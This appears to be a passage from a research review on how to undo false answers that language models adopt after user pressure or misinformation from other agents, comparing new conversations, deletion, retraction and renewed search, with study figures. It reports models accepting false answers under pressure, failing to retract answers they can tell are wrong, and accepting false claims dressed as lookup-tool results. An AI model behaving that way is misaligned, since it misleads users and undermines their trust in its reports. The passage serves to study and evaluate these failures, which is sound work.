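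A new conversation can help when the error came from the user. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, chose questions that models had answered correctly in two wordings, then pressed each model until it accepted a false answer. In 46 such cases, Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer 16 times when the conversation continued and 41 times in a new one. Other models improved less or not at all. Six larger models gave the right answer in 79 of 87 cases when the conversation continued and in 75 in a new one.

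Starting a new conversation also discards valid corrections. Dutta and colleagues tested an automatic rule for two models that had changed their answers. The program asked the question again in two new conversations and used the result only if both agreed. Persistent false answers fell from two in 200 to none. But in another 200 cases, where the user had made a valid correction, correct final answers fell from 163 to none because the new conversations didn't contain the correction.

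Deleting only the false statements avoids this problem, provided that every copy is deleted. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), AI agents shared a message board on which other agents had falsely claimed that someone was travelling all week. When the agents were asked again with the whole conversation, they repeated the falsehood in 58% of cases. Deleting the most influential message reduced this only to 50%, while deleting the repeated claims reduced it to 2%. An ordinary user can't easily do this in a chat, and an evaluator would first have to know which statements were false.

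An explicit retraction leaves the false statement in the conversation, along with a message withdrawing it. The closest evidence comes from tasks other than factual questions. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on tasks in mathematics, programming, databases and software tool use. Partway through, the user proposed a change and then either rejected or accepted it. In one task, the user suggested that someone earned $0.90 per job instead of $0.80 and then withdrew the suggestion, but GPT-5.6 Luna still calculated with $0.90.

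When the user rejected a proposed change, the models made 748 errors on tasks they had completed correctly without the interruption. The rejected content appeared in 446 of those answers, or 60%. When the user accepted the change, the models made 649 new errors, and the old requirement appeared in 201 of them, or 31%. These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers, and they include answers that only mentioned the old content in an explanation. In four models, four more rounds of clarification after the user's decision lowered average accuracy by about another three percentage points.

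It is unknown whether a retraction by the assistant works any better. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) studies why models often fail to retract answers that they can identify as wrong when asked a checking question. It links this failure to internal signs that the model treats the wrong answer as true, but it does not examine whether the error returns after a retraction.

A new search corrects an error mainly when it finds the answer. For each persistent error, Tran gave four models one sentence retrieved from a collection of documents. The top-ranked sentence corrected only 22% to 27% of the errors. The best sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76%, compared with 2% to 12% for the best sentence without it. Sentences without the answer also reduced accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly, leaving only 30% of answers correct in one model and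 65% to 78% in the others.

This fits the controlled search test by Pagadala and colleagues, in which Nemotron repeated its earlier error only when its searches had missed the page with the answer. A new search can also add an error. Shapira and colleagues found that models are especially likely to accept a false claim when it is presented as the result of a lookup tool. A live assistant can open several pages and search again, so it may do better than models that were given a single sentence.

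An evaluator could make the missing comparison by copying each conversation at the point where the error appears. One copy would continue with an instruction to search again, another with a retraction, and a third with no intervention. The evaluator would then ask the same follow-up question in all three copies and in a new conversation. The evaluator would also need to test each remedy on conversations in which the first answer was right, to count how many true claims it removes.
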